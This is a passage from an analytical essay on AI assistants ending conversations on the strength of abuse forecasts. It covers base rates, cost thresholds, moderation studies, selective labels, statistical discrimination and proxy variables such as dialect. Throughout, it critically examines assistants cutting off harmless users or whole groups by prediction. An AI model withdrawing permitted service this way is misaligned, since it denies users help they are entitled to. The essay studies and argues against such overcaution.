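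With the error rates of Tran and colleagues' best model, the same million conversations would produce about 3,800 correct flags and 340,000 false ones, a precision of about 1.1%. The volunteers' error rates would give a precision below 2%. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the test paired civil conversations with ones that derailed, and these were probably harder to tell apart than an argument and a request for a recipe. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on balanced data, and a company could choose a stricter one.

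The probability that a score implies also depends on the base rate. Kim and colleagues report that the model's average estimate when it raised an alarm was 0.72, or odds of about 2.6 to 1 that the conversation would derail. The model learned from data in which half the conversations derailed. At a base rate of 0.5%, the starting odds are 1 to 199, so the same evidence gives odds of 2.6 to 199, a probability of about 1.3% if the conversations are otherwise alike. A company that treated 0.72 as the actual probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 50.

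### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether a precision of 31% is good enough depends on what the system does to the people it flags. Let p be the probability that a conversation is abusive or will become so. If the system acts, it averts a loss L with probability p, and it wrongs a harmless user at a cost C with probability 1 − p. Acting is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

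If wrongly closing a conversation does four times as much harm as rightly closing one prevents (C = 4L), the system should close a conversation only when the probability of abuse exceeds 80%. If a mistaken warning does only L/4 of harm and a correct one still prevents L, the threshold for warning is 20%.

In the illustration, warning all 14,450 flagged users would prevent a loss of 4,500 L and cause a loss of about 2,500 L, a net gain. Closing all their conversations would prevent the same loss but cause a loss of 39,800 L. Closing some flagged conversations might still be justified, because 31% is only the average probability of abuse, and the probability for a particular conversation could be 95%.

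The hard part is deciding what to count in C and L. Users bear most of C, but the company sets its value. L includes only the harm that acting prevents, which may be much less than the harm the abuse does. If a warning stops only half of the abuse, L is halved, the threshold for the warning rises from 20% to 33%, and warning everyone in the illustration is no longer justified.

Acting on a forecast averts only the abuse that would come before the assistant could react, since an assistant that ignores the forecast can still respond to the first insult. On a forum that might be a lot, because a person has already read the attack by the time a moderator deletes it. In a chat with an assistant, it may be one rude message to a system that may or may not be capable of being harmed. If closing the conversation early averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 80% to about 98%. This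 is a strong reason against hard disengagement on a forecast, even before considering fairness. Even if a user is working toward a dangerous request, where a single answer could do great damage, the assistant can refuse that request when it arrives.

The rule also adds up gains and losses across different people, so following it can mean cutting off a harmless user because the total gains outweigh the losses. Cutting someone off for that reason would not count as accountability in Lange and colleagues' sense, whatever the threshold.

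### Do warnings and explanations work?

The cost rule supports graduated responses, which start mild and become more severe as the probability of abuse rises. Facebook's system worked this way in 2022. Its software scored each comment and hid those that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, the software deleted it and warned the author.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used these thresholds to measure the effects of the interventions across 412 million comments. Comments that score just above a threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, so if the people who wrote them behave differently afterward, the intervention is the likely reason. Among first-time offenders just below the deletion threshold, Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 further comments per person in the following week. Deletion with a warning reduced this by about 0.12, or half,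 and the reduction persisted over four weeks. The warned users also commented less at first, but that effect faded.

Hiding a comment, which did not involve a warning, had no detectable effect on later behavior. This fits the idea that people behave better after learning that they broke a rule, although deletion is also harsher than hiding and Facebook applied it to worse comments. If being notified is what improves behavior, an assistant that quietly gives a rude user less thorough answers probably won't make that user more polite.

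Explanations seem to help as well. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining content removals on Reddit reduced later rule-breaking. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes two experiments with gentler measures. In one, people who were asked to reconsider offensive tweets later wrote fewer of them. In the other, people became more civil when a tool showed them that a conversation might be going awry. This use of a forecast is much easier to defend, because it informs the people in the conversation and leaves them free to continue. Even so, Kim and colleagues report that 62% of users described false alarms as a common issue.

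Other results are less encouraging. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) finds that removing comments on ChangeMyView made the commenters less likely to break the rules again but did not otherwise improve their behavior. Reddit "quarantined" two forums, r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, making them harder to reach without banning them. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) finds that existing users remained as misogynistic and racist as before. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews such studies, concludes that no action works equally well for all users and settings, and favors gradual, personalized moderation.

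Mild penalties are not always the best ones either. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, ran two experiments with about 774,000 users of the gaming platform Roblox. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, the first compared suspensions of an hour and a day after a first violation, and the second compared one day and three days after a second violation. The longer suspensions worked better, even for first-time violators. But Roblox had already judged that these users had broken a rule. If suspensions were based on predictions, making them longer would do more harm to each harmless person flagged, and there could be many such people.

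Notice and appeal lower C in the cost rule. A harmless user who learns why the assistant disengaged, and who can resume within a minute, loses little. An appeal is most useful when the reviewer can examine the abuse itself, such as insults in the transcript. If the assistant ended the chat because it expected insults, the reviewer can read only the messages that came before that decision.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

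Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who must make a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Likewise, a user whom an assistant cuts off early cannot send the polite messages that would have shown the prediction was wrong.

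Suppose the system in the illustration closes all 14,450 flagged conversations before any abuse occurs. About 0.05% of the 985,550 conversations that continue, or 500, turn abusive. The company sees very little abuse and may well credit the system, but its log would look the same if all the closed conversations had been harmless. If the company then labels the closed conversations as abusive and trains the next version on them, the training data will include all 9,950 false positives as confirmed cases.

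Standard statistical corrections give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones, so they work only if some such cases exist. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that these corrections often fail under selective labels and warn that a model trained this way may be prone to systemic discrimination. More recent methods still face this difficulty. To determine how well an algorithm performs, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A system that closes every conversation above a fixed threshold violates that assumption, but a company could satisfy it by letting a few flagged conversations continue.

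A warning leaves the conversation open, so the company can see how the user behaves next, but the warning may have changed that behavior. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such intervention effects as a separate problem from selective labels. If a user stays polite after a warning, the warning may have worked, or the user may have been harmless all along. Rudeness is also ambiguous, because the user may resent the accusation or may have been about to turn rude anyway.

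Disengaging over a user's conduct mostly avoids these problems, since the abuse is already in the transcript. They are most likely to arise when a system disengages because a user resembles abusive ones. If it shuts out new users at their first message because they write like banned users, they have no chance to show that they would have been polite, even if most of them would have been.

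## Statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by group averages

A system that turns away new users because they write like banned ones judges individuals by what other people did. Employers have long done something similar, which economists call statistical discrimination. It means treating a person differently because of beliefs about the average or spread of a group, without any dislike of the group. Economists have worked out when it happens and whom it hurts. None of the published policies described so far includes an instruction for an assistant to do this, so the theory applies here to a system that a company could build. All the numbers about users below are invented.

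### Dislike and prediction

An older theory attributes discrimination to dislike. In the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, the economist Gary Becker argues that some employers, workers and customers have "tastes for discrimination": they will give up money to avoid dealing with a group. The amount they will give up measures how prejudiced they are. Prejudice lowers the group's wages, so an employer who refuses to hire its members passes up good workers at low wages. If a minimum wage or an equal-pay law stops those wages from falling, refusing costs the employer nothing, so Becker expects employers to refuse more often.

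An AI company would also lose very little money by acting on such a taste. Everyone on the same plan usually pays the same price, so members of a disliked group can't make themselves more attractive as customers by offering to pay more. Cutting off a free user may even save the company money on computing.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described discrimination by employers who have no such distaste. He compared them to a traveler in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel will sometimes have the better dinner, but the rule makes sense if the traveler believes the hotel is worse at least half the time and checking the restaurants is too much trouble. Likewise, an employer who wants to maximize profit will use sex or skin color as a stand-in for missing information if the employer believes one group is less qualified on average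 and finding out about each applicant is expensive. That belief might come from the employer's own experience or from common opinion about how people grow up.

Group prediction looks like the more likely problem for assistants, since software doesn't obviously have tastes, but preference-based discrimination is possible too. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) attributes discrimination to preferences if the decision-maker sets a different threshold for each group, and to beliefs if the decision-maker expects different things of each group. A company that cut off one group at a lower level of estimated hostility would therefore be discriminating in roughly Becker's sense, whatever anyone at the company felt.

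Phelps did not claim to know whether most discrimination was statistical, and added that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Nearly fifty years later, the review *Race Discrimination* (2020) reported substantial evidence of discrimination but found that economists know little about how much of the disparity between groups it explains.

### Combining a message with a group average

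Phelps turned the idea into a statistical model, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out more simply. In their version, an employer wants to know a worker's true skill but sees only a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. For an assistant, the hidden quantity is how hostile a user really is, and the score is whatever signal the system extracts from a message. If both the hostility and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

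estimated hostility = (1 − b) × group mean + b × signal.

Here b is the reliability of the signal, a number between 0 and 1. It equals the variance (a measure of spread) of true hostility divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. When the errors are small compared with the differences among users, b is close to 1 and the estimate follows the message, but when the errors are comparatively large, b is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the group average.

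Someone who scores 60 in a group that averages 20 is probably more hostile than most of the group, but error has probably also pushed their score up. The formula discounts the score to remove the part that is likely to be error.

Suppose two users send the same message, with a signal of 60 and a reliability of 0.5. The mean is 20 for Group X and 30 for Group Y.

- User from Group X: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40
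- User from Group Y: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45

A threshold of 42 cuts off only the user from Group Y. The company applies the same threshold to everybody, but a member of Group X reaches it with a signal of 64 and a member of Group Y with a signal of 54, so the two groups face different limits on what they may write.

Aigner and Cain would not call this economic discrimination. By their definition, a group suffers discrimination when its average pay is out of line with its average productivity, and here the estimates average 20 in Group X and 30 in Group Y, matching the true group averages. But users with the same true hostility get different estimates depending on their group. If two users both have a true hostility of 40, their signals will also average 40 over many messages, but single-message estimates will average 30 for the member of Group X and 35 for the member of Group Y. Aigner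 and Cain call the equivalent gap between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing", but take some comfort that it shrinks as employers learn more. Whether the gap wrongs the user even when both group averages are correct is a moral question that can't be answered with the formula.

### When the signal is less reliable for one group

Groups with the same average can still get different estimates. Suppose both groups now have a mean of 20, but the classifier's reliability is 0.8 for Group X and 0.4 for Group Y, perhaps because it often misunderstands how members of Group Y write.

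| Signal | Estimate for Group X (b = 0.8) | Estimate for Group Y (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 36 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 |

A hostile-looking message counts more heavily against a member of Group X, but a very polite one also counts more in their favor, so whether they are disadvantaged depends on the message.

In hiring, this usually hurts the group with the less reliable test. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. In their extreme example, employers hire only people whose predicted skill is above average, and the test measures skill perfectly for white applicants and not at all for Black applicants. Employers hire half of the white applicants and none of the Black applicants, although the two groups are equally able, because nothing a Black applicant does can raise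 their predicted skill above the average.

Disengagement reverses this because a high signal counts against the user. With a threshold of 42, a member of Group X loses service at a signal of 47.5, and a member of Group Y only at 75. An unreliable signal seems to protect Group Y.

That protection exists only if someone has measured the signal's reliability separately for each group. If Group Y is a small minority, a system trained on everybody will learn a weight close to 0.8 and apply it to all users. Suppose that true hostility has a variance of 100 in both groups, so that about 1.4% of each group is above 42. A system with the correct weights would cut off about 0.7% of Group X and 0.03% of Group Y. With a weight of 0.8 for everyone, it would still cut off 0.7% of Group X, but 4.1% of Group Y, because the larger errors in Group Y's signals produce more extreme scores and the weight doesn't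 discount them enough. A system can therefore disadvantage a group without any assumption about that group, just by giving the signal the same weight for everyone.

Caution can also put a group at a disadvantage because its signal is less reliable. Aigner and Cain consider employers who dislike uncertainty and so mark down workers whose skill is hard to predict. Once the system has seen a user's message, the remaining variance in its estimate of that user's hostility is 100 × (1 − b), which is 20 for Group X and 60 for Group Y. If a cautious company adds half of this variance to each estimate, a signal of 60 gives 62 for Group X and 66 for Group Y, which reverses the order in the table.

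Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect was large. Big employers can absorb a few mistakes, less cautious employers will compete for the undervalued workers, and a large penalty gives people a reason to develop better tests, such as tests in a foreign worker's native language. An AI company with millions of users can also absorb the occasional rude conversation. Heavy caution makes more sense if the company fears that a single conversation could help someone commit violence, though the assistant could simply refuse the dangerous request.

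### False beliefs about a group

So far the system has had the right averages. Suppose instead that Group Y's mean in the earlier example is really 20, but the system uses 30. The user from Group Y still gets an estimate of 45 and loses service, but the correct estimate is 40. Bohren and colleagues call this inaccurate statistical discrimination.

From outside, it can look the same as the other kinds. Each of these three companies cuts off members of Group X at a signal of 64 and members of Group Y at a signal of 54:

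| Company's reason | True mean of Group Y | Mean the company assumes | Threshold for Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| False belief | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Different standard | 20 | 20 | 37 |

If both groups were known to be equally hostile, an accurate belief could not explain the difference in treatment, but either a false belief or a harsher standard still could. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake the effects of false beliefs for prejudice. They reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. About 62% of the papers tried to distinguish dislike from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

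The distinction matters because economists sometimes call statistical discrimination "efficient", and that defense fails if the beliefs are wrong. It also affects the remedy, since correct information may fix a false belief but won't change the behavior of a company that has deliberately set a harsher standard.

Bohren and colleagues trace false beliefs to two broad sources. People form stereotypes by exaggerating whatever sets a group apart, so someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states may conclude that most Floridians are old. A rational person can also be wrong for lack of information, as when an employer doesn't realize that only the best members of one group apply for the job.

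Past moderation could easily mislead an AI company in this second way. Suppose each group has 1,000 conversations, 20 of them abusive. Moderators review all of Group Y's conversations, because other software has marked them as suspicious, but only half of Group X's. If they judge every conversation they review correctly, they will log about 10 abusive conversations from Group X and 20 from Group Y. A system that learns from this log and counts unreviewed conversations as harmless will treat Group Y as twice as abusive as Group X. If the moderators also mistake 10 of Group Y's harmless conversations for abuse, the ratio becomes three to one.

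This can happen without anyone disliking Group Y, and more data of the same kind would only make the system more confident. Bohren and colleagues describe "learning traps", in which false beliefs persist because decisions produce little or no feedback. Closing conversations before any abuse occurs would create such a trap.

An AI company can compute the average hostility its system predicts for each group and compare it with the abuse that follows, as long as it leaves enough of the flagged conversations open and has fair labels for them. This gives it an advantage over an employer, because people may not know their own beliefs or may not disclose them when asked, as Bohren and colleagues suggest doing.

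### Beliefs that make themselves true

A belief about a group can also become accurate because people act on it. The economist Kenneth Arrow developed this version of the theory in a paper for a 1971 conference at Princeton, published in Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in labor markets*. Phelps had taken the differences between groups as given, but Arrow showed that employers can end up with different beliefs about two groups that start out the same, because employers' beliefs affect whether investing in skills pays, and therefore how much workers invest.

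In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) built on this idea to study who gets the better jobs. In their model, workers first decide whether to train, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained. An employer who thinks that few members of a group have trained demands a higher score from its members. If the higher standard makes training less likely to lead to a better job, fewer of them train, which confirms the employer's belief.

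With assistants, the investment would be civility: rereading an angry message before sending it, or explaining a problem for the fourth time without an insult. A user makes the effort if

cost of the effort < value of the service × reduction in the risk of losing it.

If the burden of staying civil varies evenly between users, from nothing to the full value of the service, the share who make the effort equals the reduction in their risk of losing the service. If civility lowers that risk from 60% to 5% in Group X, 55% of the group will make the effort. If it lowers the risk only from 80% to 60% in Group Y, 20% will. The company will find that Group Y really is less civil and may think its strictness was justified.

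Beliefs alone could not produce those numbers, though. Coate and Loury assume that the test works equally well for both groups and that a worse result is always stronger evidence against a worker. Under those assumptions, if the signal separated Group Y's users as well as it separates Group X's, a rule that cut off 60% of civil users would also cut off at least 83% of careless ones. In Group Y it cuts off only 80% of careless users, which implies that the signal is less reliable for that group.

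Another of their examples shows the effect that beliefs alone can have. It uses a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. For an assistant, suppose the classifier rates civil users as civil 20% of the time and unclear 80% of the time. It rates careless users as hostile 70% of the time and unclear 30% of the time. These rates are the same for both groups. The company always cuts off users rated hostile, and cuts off those rated unclear if it thinks most such users in their group are careless. It starts out trusting Group X and distrusting Group Y.

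| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does after an unclear reading | Continues | Cuts the user off |
| Risk of losing service for a civil user | 0% | 80% |
| Risk of losing service for a careless user | 70% | 100% |
| Share of the group that makes the effort | 70% | 20% |
| Careless users as a share of unclear readings | 14% | 60% |

The last row confirms both beliefs. Most people with unclear readings in Group X are civil and most of those in Group Y are careless, so the company has no reason to change its rule for either group. Yet the groups began with the same costs and the same signal, and if the company had started by distrusting Group X instead, the columns would be swapped. The company is also worse off, because it deals with more careless users than it would if it trusted everyone. Coate and Loury point out that, even when the evidence fits, it is a mistake to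 attribute such a gap to the nature of the group.

Forcing equal outcomes doesn't always break the loop. Coate and Loury study a rule that requires employers to give the better jobs to both groups at the same rate. Under some conditions the rule eliminates the stereotype, but under others employers comply by lowering the standard for the group they distrust, which weakens that group's reason to train.

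In the example above, the company cuts off 21% of Group X. If Group Y is small, the company's best way to cut off only 21% of it too is to excuse every unclear reading and 57% of the hostile ones. A careless member of Group Y then has a 30% risk of losing service and a civil one has none, so 30% of the group makes the effort to be civil. That is better than 20% but well below Group X's 70%. Coate and Loury call such a result patronizing.

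The more direct remedy is to treat the same test result the same way for everyone, which gives both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set this aside because a regulator can't see everything an employer relied on. That objection is weaker for software, because a company or an outside auditor can run the same conversation through the system twice, changing only the sign of group membership.

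### Do users know enough to respond?

Coate and Loury's loop depends on people knowing roughly what standard they face and planning around it. That is plausible for jobs, because a career is worth years of preparation. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) also induced statistical discrimination between people playing firms and workers, but participants in such games normally know the rules and payoffs.

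Users of an assistant know much less. Even Claude's users, who can read Anthropic's general conditions for ending a conversation, don't know how often it happens. A company that acted on a hidden hostility score might publish nothing. Users then couldn't work out how much a politer message would reduce their risk, and few would compare their experiences with those of people in another group. Similarly, Facebook's moderation detectably changed people's behavior only when it came with a warning.

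For these reasons, the loop is probably weak or absent in a single conversation with an assistant. It becomes more plausible if people lose access repeatedly, or if they depend on one assistant for work and discuss how it behaves with colleagues. A programmer who has had three conversations ended despite being polite may well conclude that politeness makes no difference.

A belief about a group could also become self-fulfilling without users knowing about the rule. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 users in a group are civil and 50 are abusive, and that the system often cuts off people in that group by mistake. If half of the civil users stop using the product and all the abusive ones come back, the abusive share rises from 5% to 9.5%. This assumes that abusive users are more persistent, which may not be true. Mistaken disengagement might also make people angry, and the company would then record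 their anger as confirmation of its belief.

Breaking the loop should be easier for an AI company than for most employers. In Coate and Loury's main model, no employer can do it alone, because workers train before they know whom they will work for. But they note that a sole employer who understood the problem would test its beliefs by trying different standards. An AI company sets the whole rule for its own assistant, so it could give the benefit of the doubt to a group it distrusts, tell users so, and see how they behave.

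### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Aigner and Cain doubt that employers' false beliefs about a group can last, because employers compete for workers. An employer who underrates a group overpays other workers and loses business to rivals who judge better. Aigner and Cain add that the argument fails if every current and potential employer makes the same mistake.

Nobody bids for chatbot users in that way. A rival that accepts a wrongly rejected user gains one subscription, or perhaps an unprofitable free account, so it has little incentive to find out who else has been misjudged. Users can still switch to another assistant, which limits the harm to them, but switching won't help much if the other product runs on the same model or uses a classifier with the same faults.

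Further evidence is also much cheaper in a conversation. Phelps's employer relies on group averages because learning about each applicant costs too much, whereas an assistant can usually wait for the next message. If each message has a reliability of 0.5 and the errors are independent, the average signal from n messages has a reliability of n ÷ (n + 1). The ten-point difference between the group means then affects the estimates less and less:

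| Messages | Reliability | Gap between estimates for the same average signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

A company that acts on the first message therefore chooses to rely on the group average when that average most affects the prediction. Waiting for more messages helps much less if the classifier keeps making the same error. A classifier that misreads a user's dialect will probably misread it in all nine messages, and averaging the results will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

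The company chooses how closely to examine each group. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) models an employer who decides how much costly information to gather about workers, who in turn decide whether to invest in their skills. In the model, an impartial outcome is always possible, and in that outcome the employer also gathers information impartially. For an assistant, that would mean checking ambiguous messages from either group in the same way, such as by asking a clarifying question or running a slower, more accurate check.

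Finally, the formula contains a group mean, but a real system may not store one. A classifier has weights for words and patterns, and a language model has billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Engineers could find no belief about Group Y to delete, even though the system treats members of Group Y as though their average were 30. Phelps mentions that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned players behind an opaque screen so that the judges heard only the music. A text chat already hides the user's face, but the system has to read the user's words, which may also reveal the group.

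## Proxy variables that stand in for group membership

A proxy variable is a feature, such as dialect, that carries information about group membership into a decision that does not use membership directly. Ordinary text contains many of them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, crowds at the Mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The post's writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games opening ceremony. The post mentions no city or age, but these details point to someone in Doha aged about 28 to 33.

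A system that cuts off users could sort them by race, disability or nationality without receiving that information. Researchers disagree about when this is discrimination, partly because they define proxies differently.

### What models infer from a conversation

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described their own demographics. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common category. When the model got country or gender right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the history.

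The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

The researchers asked the model for these guesses, and an assistant might never make one while helping someone with a recipe. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether unstated traits affect what models do even when no one asks for a guess. They generated matched conversations that differed only in cues such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, then had five models recommend films. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white people had no significant effect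 on any of them.

The size of the change often correlated with a difference in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In three of the models, the researchers tried removing that difference. This often reduced the change more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping.

Recommending a film is very different from ending a conversation, and these models were fairly small. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), by contrast, finds that speech models made limited use of demographic cues in users' voices. A proxy may also have a different effect from the trait itself. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), telling a model that the user was Black made refusals more likely, but conveying this through dialect instead removed almost all of the increase. The evidence that models can infer group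 membership is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they withdraw help because of it.

### Why ignoring membership fails

The simplest safeguard is to keep group membership out of the system's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this is ineffective because other features, alone or in combination, encode the same information. An assistant can't remove those features the way a lender could delete applicants' zip codes, because it needs the user's words to answer the question.

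Ignoring group membership can also fail when the system does not try to reconstruct it. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 10,000 users. In both groups, 1% of users are abusive, and 80% of them swear. Among civil users, 10% swear in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive users who swear | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Civil users who swear | 990 of 9,900 | 2,970 of 9,900 |
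| Chance that a swearing user is abusive | 7.5% | 2.6% |

If a rule that flags users for swearing mistakenly flags 10% of civil users in group A and 30% in group B, hiding group membership from the rule won't help group B, because the rule never used membership.

A system that estimates probabilities without knowing the groups has the same problem. Of the 4,120 users who swear, 160 are abusive, so the system assigns each user who swears a 3.9% chance of being abusive. That is about half the correct figure for group A and one and a half times the correct figure for group B.

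Suppose the company warns anyone whose chance of being abusive is above 3%. Without group membership as an input, the system warns everyone who swears, including 3,960 civil users. Adding membership limits the warnings to swearing users in group A, 990 of whom are civil. The system then misses all 100 abusive users in group B instead of 20 of them, but its total mistakes fall from 4,000 to 1,110.

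More accurate estimates don't always lead to fewer warnings, though. If the threshold were 5%, a system that didn't use group membership would warn nobody, while one that did would still warn those 990 civil users in group A.

### Four definitions of a proxy

The loosest definition of a proxy is any feature that correlates with group membership. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares this definition with stricter ones and warns that it would let an auditor go "proxy fishing", because almost any feature correlates at least weakly with race. For example, a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait correlates with race, but using it to predict sickle-cell disease is hardly using it as a stand-in for race.

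Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require two things. Some component of the system must be strongly associated with the group, and it must influence the output. The association has to run both ways, so that the component predicts the group and the group predicts the component. They measure it as

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X, Z),

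where X is the component, Z is the group and H measures uncertainty. H(X|Z) is how uncertain X remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result runs from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes if the component's value is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person.

In the swearing example, influence is about 0.33 but association is only about 0.03. A company that required an association of even 0.1 would find no proxy, although the rule wrongly flags three times as many civil users in group B as in group A. A rule can therefore harm a group a great deal even when the feature it uses predicts membership in that group poorly.

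This definition is better at catching deliberate concealment. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses zip codes to favor white applicants, but hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in taking one. Similarly, an assistant could cut off speakers of one dialect after their first message and an equal share of everyone else after they had said goodbye. The rates would match, so only someone who inspected the program would see the trick. Engineers can do that with a decision tree, but it is much harder with a language model. The internal signal that Yan and colleagues found suggests it may be partly possible.

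In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use a causal diagram to trace how group membership affects a decision. They label some variables between the two as proxies, which should not affect the decision. Others are "resolving" variables, which membership influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a lower share of women than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. Choice of department is a resolving variable for anyone who accepts it as a fair reason for the gap.

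Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to the remaining paths. A skeptic objects to every path from group to decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, whereas someone with a more benevolent view objects only to paths through a proxy. If nobody has labeled swearing as a resolving variable or a proxy, only the skeptic will object to the rule in the illustration. They prove that a discriminatory process and an acceptable one can produce identical data, so data alone can't settle the matter.

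Formally, a decision R involves no proxy discrimination through a proxy P if

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Here "do" means setting the proxy to a chosen value and letting whatever depends on it change as a result. If P is dialect, rewriting users' messages in another dialect should not change the pattern of decisions.

This approach gives another reason why ignoring a proxy may not work. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores messages in a certain dialect 15 points too high. A system that uses these scores can subtract the 15 points only if the dialect is also one of its inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues show that removing a proxy from the inputs is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any of the other inputs.

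Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that whether a feature is a proxy depends on why it is useful. They describe a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it reveals genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It probably isn't a proxy for race, even if most of the people charged more are African American, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that already included race.

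Suppose teenagers are ruder to assistants than adults are, and the system has no data on users' ages. It might learn to treat homework questions as a sign that a user will be rude, though homework is related to rudeness only through age. If the system had users' ages, homework questions would no longer help it predict rudeness. Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI systems will inevitably find such substitutes when a hidden trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. Removing the obvious substitutes only leads the system to less obvious ones.

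By this definition, the swearing rule is not proxy discrimination. Swearing predicts abuse within each group, and its predictive value doesn't come from its correlation with group membership, because the two groups are equally abusive. Prince and Schwarcz would call the harm to group B disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more than another.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a related test, from a draft rule by Colorado's insurance regulator, that compares a model without group membership to one that includes it. If a variable's weight changes, the regulator takes this as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. In a simple linear model of the illustration, swearing raises the estimated chance of abuse by 3.6 percentage points when the model leaves out membership and 3.9 when it includes it. The test would therefore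 flag swearing, even though a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense should become less useful once the system knows the group.

Tschantz concludes that no definition is clearly right and the term covers a cluster of related concerns. Kilbertus and colleagues' approach seems the most useful for a company designing disengagement rules, because it requires the company to state which reasons for cutting someone off it is prepared to defend. Its weakness is that people can disagree about both the arrows and the labels.

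### Hard cases

Each feature below would count as a proxy under the loosest definition if it correlated with the group shown. Those correlations are assumptions for the sake of argument.

| Feature and group | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity (group B above) | Weak association, strong influence | Depends on whether swearing is an accepted reason | No, it predicts abuse within each group |
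| Dialect (race) | Yes, if part of the system tracks it closely and affects the output | Yes, since dialect is not a fair reason | Yes, if it is useful because it reveals race |
| Capital letters (low vision) | Weak association | Yes, if the user types them to read more easily | No, if they are useful as a sign of anger |
| Speech-to-text errors (disability) | Weak association, since many people dictate | Yes, the user never chose the words | Only if they are useful because they reveal disability |
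| Blunt second-language phrasing (nationality) | Depends on how many native speakers are equally blunt | Yes, unless bluntness is an accepted reason | Only if it is useful because it reveals nationality |
| Network location (nationality) | Strong association for country | Yes, since location is not a fair reason | Yes, if it is useful because of a national average |
| Previous flags (any group) | Usually a weak association | Depends on what caused the flag | Only if they are useful because they reveal the group |

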